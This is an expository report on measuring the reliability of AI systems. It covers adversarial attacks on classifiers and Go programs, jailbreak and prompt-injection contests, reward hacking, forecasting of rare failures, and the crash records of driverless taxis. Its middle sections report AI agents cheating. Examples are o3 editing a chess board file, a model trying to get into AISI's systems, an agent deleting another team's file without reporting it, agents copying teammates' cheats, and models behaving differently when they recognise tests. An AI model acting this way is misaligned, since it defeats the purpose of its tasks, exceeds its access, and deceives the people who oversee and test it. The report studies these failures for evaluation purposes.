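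Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. With o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions, such as sending a refund, can't be undone.

Using several different models may not help much either. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so it is wrong to multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often they would all fail. Butler and Finelli had the same concern about separately written versions of aircraft software.

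More reasoning can reduce both kinds of error, but it helps some skills far more than others. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. This is compatible with the finding that long reasoning is associated with random error, because a model tends to reason for longer on questions it has trouble answering, whereas a larger reasoning allowance gives it more chances to catch a mistake. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger allowances made most models' errors slightly less random.

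### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. For example, one may always fail the same task while the other fails tasks at random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately would add little for a perfect model, which would automatically be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. They consider this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

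In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think reliability would stop being a separate concern for unsupervised, high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They acknowledge that a straight-line extension of the trend would bring agents to full reliability in three years. But they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so progress would look increasingly slow on a percentage scale.

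The newest results on easy questions give the sceptic some support. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right in Humanity's First Exam, and its pass^4 on individual questions was almost the same, at 97.5%, so repeating a question revealed hardly anything new. Consistency also improved faster than accuracy. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, errors on single attempts fell by about a third, from 3.2% to 2.2%, while the shortfall in family pass^4 fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%, though both shortfall figures have margins of error of about four to six points.

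The reply from Rabanser and colleagues still holds for longer work. GPT-6 Astra, which answered 96.8% of the easy questions correctly on one attempt, completed only 58.3% of its attempts at the business tasks that Li and colleagues set. At that level, a company can't tell from an average which tasks it may safely hand over.

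## Experiments with hostile inputs and badly specified goals

Some researchers deliberately try to make a system fail, either by looking for an input that misleads it or by giving it a goal that it can meet in a way nobody wanted. These experiments can reveal weaknesses that years of ordinary use would miss. But because the experimenters choose the situation, the failure rate they measure can be very different from the rate in ordinary use.

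### Why a small change can mislead a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a learned system get it wrong. Unlike natural distribution shift, the change is deliberate.

A very simple classifier shows why a deliberately chosen alteration to an image can have much more effect than a random one. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers. If all the weights are the same size and each number moves up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel out. The total typically changes by √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of changing one number. If every change instead pushes the total in the same direction, the total changes by 150,528 times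 that effect. The chosen alteration therefore changes the total about 388 times as much as the random one, although a person might not notice either.

Neural networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. They can also rely on faint patterns that people don't see but that predict the right label in the training photographs. The ICRC warned in 2019 that tricking systems this way worsens existing problems of predictability and reliability, and that image-recognition systems make mistakes a human never would.

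The best-known demonstration on a physical object comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier, trained on American road signs, labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. A driver would have seen a stop sign with some stickers on it. The classifier was a research network that the team could inspect in full, so the result doesn't show that a car on sale at the time would have driven through the junction.

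An attacker changes the chance of meeting a situation, which is part of the earlier failure-rate sum. An input that would come up once in a billion miles adds almost nothing to the sum until somebody finds it and presents it on purpose. The failure rate then depends on how many people want to cause the failure, which no test of the classifier can measure.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

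One might expect more capable systems to have fewer weaknesses of this kind. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is a good test of this because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network on any position but could not access the network's parameters.

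The first opponent the researchers produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different opponent, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won 97% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

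The new opponent was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so a person relying on that estimate to supervise it would have had no useful warning.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people later used the same trick to beat several other leading programs.

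KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The updated program soon beat the original opponent, but that opponent began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran further attacks on later versions. They also trained their own version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo learned to counter it.

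| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before this practice | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, with some practice against the trick | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version, against a newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

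The rows involve different opponents with different amounts of training, so they don't form a trend. But no defence held against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Training the new opponent in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Almost all the successful strategies were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations much alike and about equally easy to counter, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one separately.

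Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, but the ring strategy still beat it. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely meets a strategy it would not use, so it can keep misjudging the resulting positions indefinitely.

The program that went through nine rounds of defensive training lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had already seen, and longer look-ahead made it harder to beat. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computation. They also accepted that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

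Ordinary use can reveal little about a system's weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had ever exploited either weakness. Its record against normal opponents was accurate, but didn't show how it would perform against someone looking for a blind spot. KataGo is still an excellent tool for analysing normal games.

### How well language models resist attack

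People attack language models mainly in two ways. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Indirect injection matters more for autonomous systems because the attacker doesn't need to be the agent's user.

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a month-long public contest to make 22 models misbehave as agents. Contestants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports another contest in November 2026, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron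 3.5 Super VL. The two contests set different challenges, so their success rates can't be used to measure how much models improved.

Even 0.3% is a high rate if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 230 of them and a 95% chance after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled attacker learns from each failure and a beginner may repeat the same useless idea. How often a company's agent will fail therefore depends on who attacks it and how persistently, so the contest average doesn't predict it.

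### Goals that a system can meet in the wrong way

A system can also surprise its owner when nobody is trying to trick it. Developers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes along with it. A company that wants working software, for example, may score an agent on whether its code passes tests. Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal or score while defeating its purpose, such as by tampering with those tests. Researchers often call this reward hacking, and some call it cheating.

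A proxy can work well until somebody optimises it. Suppose a program tries candidate solutions at random and keeps the first that gets full marks. Some candidates solve the problem, and others exploit a flaw in the scoring. Then

chance of ending with an exploit = share of exploits ÷ (share of exploits + share of real solutions)

If 1% of candidates are real solutions and 0.01% are exploits, the program ends with an exploit about 1% of the time. If a harder task reduces real solutions to 0.001% of candidates, the figure rises to 91%, even though the scoring is no worse. An AI agent doesn't choose at random, and its training may have made it avoid exploits or seek them out. Still, the calculation explains why cheating is most likely where honest success is rare.

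*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who breed programs by variation and selection, describes a famous early example. One team wanted a simulated six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could adapt if a leg broke. The team's software searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how long the six feet spent on the ground. One combination required that no foot touch the ground at all, which the team thought was impossible. The software found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

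That gait was a surprise but not really a failure, since a robot with damaged feet might need it. In a less useful result from the same collection, a researcher bred simulated creatures for speed and got tall ones that scored well by falling over, which made them move fast for a moment.

Current models find exploits in much richer settings. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The experiment is good evidence that these models would cheat, but since they could not win honestly, these rates are a poor guide to how often they would cheat on a task they could complete.

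AISI created a similar situation by accident when a configuration error made one of its cybersecurity tasks impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### How often agents cheat in tests

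The Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on the same set of tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that resemble ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

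In early December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Small differences mean little because there were so few scenarios. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

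An average cheating rate, like an average success rate, can hide failures concentrated in a few tasks. A company whose work resembled one of those tasks would see much more cheating than the average.

Resisting attacks and working honestly seem to be separate qualities. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection but cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to, and saw no clear trend with capability. It concludes that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

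All these figures depend on someone detecting the cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two detection methods on one set of runs. Flagging suspiciously high scores found three cases, and using an AI model to read the transcripts found four. Two cases were found by both methods, so the total was five. If the methods had missed cases independently, the best estimate of the true number would be 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six. The estimate would be higher if some kinds of cheating escape both methods, and METR warned that its count could be a significant underestimate.

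Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by planting loopholes in command-line tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but a real task may contain fewer loopholes or more tempting ones.

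### Why one model can have many cheating rates

Cheating rates for similar tasks can differ widely between studies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Part of the gap arises because NIST counted all runs, not just successful ones, but the 2026 figure would still be about 15% if calculated that way. The studies also covered different models and used different detection methods. NIST cautions that its numbers record what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

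When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned models that cheating meant automatic failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more than before, though some of those increases may be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, so a rule against one shortcut may encourage another.

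Reports from ordinary use can't yet show how often agents reward hack. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified complaints about agents. A classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, but nobody knows how many tasks those agents completed without a complaint.

Other agents' behavior may influence an agent even more than instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on shared problems and could see their teammates' submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even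 when it was labeled "rejected".

Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat again on a new problem, even with no submissions to look at: 70% did so, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of agents working alone can therefore greatly underestimate how often agents cheat in a team. Agents that can read the same record also don't fail independently, so a company can't count on one to make up for another's cheating.

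## Studies of whether failures can be foreseen

Anyone who gives an AI system a task is predicting where it will fail. Before customers send any refund requests, for example, a company has to decide which ones its agent may handle. Rabanser and colleagues report that unreliability was the most frequently cited concern about AI in a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. This category covered invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. The result does not show whether people can tell in advance which answers will be wrong.

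### What people infer from a few answers

Most users judge a model from a few exchanges. Someone who sees it solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with elementary mathematics, because a person who can solve that problem can also do the simpler math.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people inferring from a language model's answer to one question how it would do on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so over seven rounds the team trained a small language model to find pairs that would.

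People generalised in fairly consistent ways. The small model predicted whether an answer would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on whether the answer was right. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones (46% versus 32%).

These inferences affect how often a system fails, because people choose its tasks. The chance of meeting each situation in the earlier failure-rate sum therefore depends on what users believe about the system. As a result, a more capable model can fail more often in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus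 problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if they come up equally often, it fails a third of the time.

Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest (0.379) for a user who requires 99%. The team concludes that larger models can give people false confidence.

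The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with the small model's predictions standing in for people's beliefs. At that setting, the score mostly measures how much people doubt the answers that a model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people gave those answers, on average, about a 60% chance of being right. The results better support the conclusion that people failed to spot the likely errors of any of the eight models.

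### Whether easy tasks are safe

A cautious user might give a model only easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether this works, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and transformed text, for example by rearranging a conference schedule. The team asked each question in 15 wordings.

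In one study, people estimated how hard the questions were, which gave the team a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. In another, people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

The models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty was a good guide to errors on average. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so checking didn't make up for the models' errors. They caught errors dependably only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

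The newer models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. The paper's title calls them "less reliable" because they seldom declined to answer, so a larger share of their failures were plausible mistakes. Many of the older models' non-answers were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which is hardly a sign of caution, though such failures are easier to notice than plausible mistakes.

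The models in both studies are long out of date. *Humanity's First Exam*, the 2026 test of easy questions, is a useful update on easy tasks, though it doesn't replicate either study. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which a leading model's failure would look absurd, so the exam is a collection of unexpected failures. Even so, the best models answered nearly all the questions correctly on a single attempt. Models are much more reliable on easy tasks than they were in 2023, but they still make some errors.

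The remaining errors are also easier to anticipate as a group. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Users can therefore take extra care with tasks that depend on reading an image. But people can also misjudge which questions are easy. Of the 315 candidate questions that the exam's writers considered easy, 64 were too hard for at least two of the four people who tried them. The exam also didn't test whether people could predict the models' mistakes, so its results don't show whether users have become better at doing so.

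More capable models may also be easier to predict from the beliefs their choices imply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single belief, inferred from a model's choices, can predict what it will choose elsewhere. The researchers fitted a statistical model to choices made under two framings of the instructions, then predicted the choices under a third. They did the same across subject areas. The strongest models came closest to acting whenever the inferred belief passed a threshold. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly less accurate in new settings than in the original one. These results don't show that the stronger models are more reliable, since a model can act consistently on a false belief.

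### Predicting success from a task's demands

A statistical model can use far more information than a person's sense of what is hard. Some of the researchers behind the 2024 study later developed a way to predict whether a model will answer a question that nobody has given it yet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe the procedure:

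1. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much it contains. A nineteenth number records how hard it would be to guess the answer.
2. The model under study answers 16,108 questions that GPT-4o has rated in this way, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
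3. A random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, learns how the 19 numbers relate to that model's successes and failures.
4. GPT-4o rates a new question, and the random forest turns the ratings into a probability of success.

The ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel. They also make the predictions easier to understand, because the method rates a model's abilities on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, one small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, has demands of 2 or less on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of that test right. It got 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of about 4 or 5.

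The team tried the method on 15 models. The table gives averages weighted toward the more accurate models. AUROC is again the chance that a success received a higher score than a failure, and the last column shows the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Where the new questions came from | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks already in the training data | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
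| A new task | 0.81 | 2 points |
| A new benchmark | 0.75 | 4 points |

Someone who knows only a model's average accuracy has to give every question the same chance of success, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a model answers 84% of questions correctly and its owner passes the fifth predicted to be riskiest to a person. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 cuts the failure rate on the remaining questions from 16% to about 8%, and an AUROC of 0.75 cuts it to about 11%. Both reductions are useful, but a company that needs 99.9% of refunds to be right would still be far from its target.

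The study's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives two likely reasons why the predictions get worse on new benchmarks. The 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and very few of the questions are hard enough to challenge the best models. The loss was greatest for models that reason at length before answering, as all the leading models now do. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

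The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Current models would get most of the 16,108 questions right, leaving fewer failures to learn from, and the team accepts that the scales will have to extend to harder questions. The results also cover only written questions. An agent's task can become harder while the agent is working on it, for example when a tool fails, and a rating of the original instruction can't reflect that.

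*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines models that estimate the probability of an outcome without having seen any examples. The models' accuracy varied greatly even between tasks built from the same dataset, so a task's subject and a model's success on a related task were both poor guides to how well it would do. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable, which fits the general overconfidence that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports.

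### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. By the 3/*p* rule, 1,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same 1,000 queries.

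A model's responses vary from run to run, so each query has some chance of producing a given behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test that tries each query once may not distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from one with a probability of one in a billion, even though the first is much more likely to produce the behaviour.

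The method measures this probability *p* for every test query and converts it to a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

where 1/*n* is the fraction of queries that score at least *ψ*, and *a* and *b* are constants. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and reversing the first formula turns that score back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes a particular one, known as the Gumbel.

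Along the line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a factor of 1.5. Two more tenfold increases take it to about −2.67 and −1.78, so the worst of 10,000 queries should produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

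The behaviour can also be likely across many queries even when it is unlikely on each one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

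An error of a factor of ten in either direction is large, but a forecast that imprecise can still be enough for a decision. A developer who wants the worst query to succeed less than once in a million attempts can act on a forecast of one in 60, because even if the forecast is ten times too high, the true rate is one in 600.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. Real answers can express the same instructions in many ways, so the team also ran a smaller test that counted useful answers in repeated samples. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a useful answer more than half the time. But the test required more than a million responses, with at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. Even a few hundred samples per query are too few to measure a probability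 of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities, by steering the search through the model's internal activations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts could use these estimates as inputs.

The forecasts depend on a few assumptions. They use only the ten highest scores, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate, and the sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave. The team checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. It expects the line to extend to billions of queries, but that is hard to check before release. The most important assumption is that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. This assumption fails when attackers change their approach after a model refuses, or when ordinary users find new uses for a model.

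### When tests differ from real use

Anyone who forecasts from tests assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. The second International AI Safety Report warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

More testing can be useless if a model recognises tests. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low. Jones and colleagues' method would also underestimate this agent's failures, because the elicitation probabilities it extrapolates from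 would be too low.

Test results can fail to carry over to real use for more ordinary reasons. For example, the gap between METR's time horizons and the work records of OpenAI and Google could exist simply because real requests are messier than test tasks.

Building tests from real traffic addresses both problems. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from a model's past use or from a small trial release. A chatbot can't tell a test from a real request if the test is an exact copy. Agents are harder to test this way because testers must also simulate the databases, websites and people the agent deals with, and an unconvincing simulation may reveal that it is a test. Past traffic also can't include uses that people haven't found yet.

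Forecasting can also continue after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far in real user queries, as a warning of how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. Because these queries are recent, the method is less vulnerable to changes in what people ask, but the model is already in use.

### Which failures are foreseeable, and how far ahead

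Users can foresee broad tendencies, such as more errors on harder questions or on pictures. Someone who has a model's results on thousands of rated questions can also rank new questions by risk, provided they resemble the old ones. Forecasting rare behaviour is mostly limited to developers, who can calculate a response's probability directly. Outsiders usually have to estimate it from repeated attempts. In each case, someone has to specify the kind of failure first, because a forecast about dangerous chemicals doesn't help predict whether a system will delete files.

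How long a forecast lasts depends partly on how heavily people use the system. A forecast for 90,000 queries covers three months for an agent that receives 1,000 refund requests a day. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would reach 90,000 in about eight seconds, although only queries of the kind tested would count toward that total.

A forecast can also become outdated before the period it covers ends. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about reliability applies to one configuration and may no longer be valid after a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow around it. They recommend recording every such change and retesting whatever it affects. If the refund company switches to a new model one month into its three-month forecast, the remaining two months of the forecast describe a system it no longer uses.

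## The road record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have produced the largest public record of an autonomous system working in an open environment. Most of that record comes from one company, Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo. They had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They have also repeated some odd mistakes, such as driving into closed freeway lanes, in one case three days after a software update meant to reduce the problem.

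### Crash rates

Since 2021, companies have had to report their automated cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo compares its reported crashes with an estimate of the number that human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data.

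Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Because the reports to NHTSA include scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, the researchers read the descriptions of crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Including doubtful cases, they counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

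| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, to June 2026: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024: reportable to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
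| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024: any injury | 14 | 75 | 81% (68–89%) |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. Their intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, while human drivers would have had about 169. The Waymo car was probably the one in front in most of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

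*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it could include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could cause others to hit them, which would make this ratio look better than it should, but Jang found no sign of that.

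In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh points out that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. These are the likely reasons for the good average.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Nobody records all of human drivers' crashes, so researchers estimate the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles and the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. For injury crashes, it also divides the human rate by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of such crashes to the police.

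Without that last correction, the result would still show a reduction in injury crashes, but of about 74% instead of 82%, and the number avoided would fall from Waymo's estimate of 841 to about 510. The correction is also a national average, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

The weighting by district matters most in San Francisco. Without the under-reporting correction, Waymo's baseline in Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as Teoh and colleagues found. In San Francisco, it is about 4.6, while theirs is 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area, but Waymo's taxis drive mainly in dense districts, where people crash more often. Some weighting is clearly fair, but a 3.6-fold difference is a lot to attribute to it, and the baselines may also differ in other ways, such as the years they cover.

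Without the weighting, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is smaller. Teoh and colleagues found that its rate of police-reportable crashes there was 35% lower than human drivers', compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

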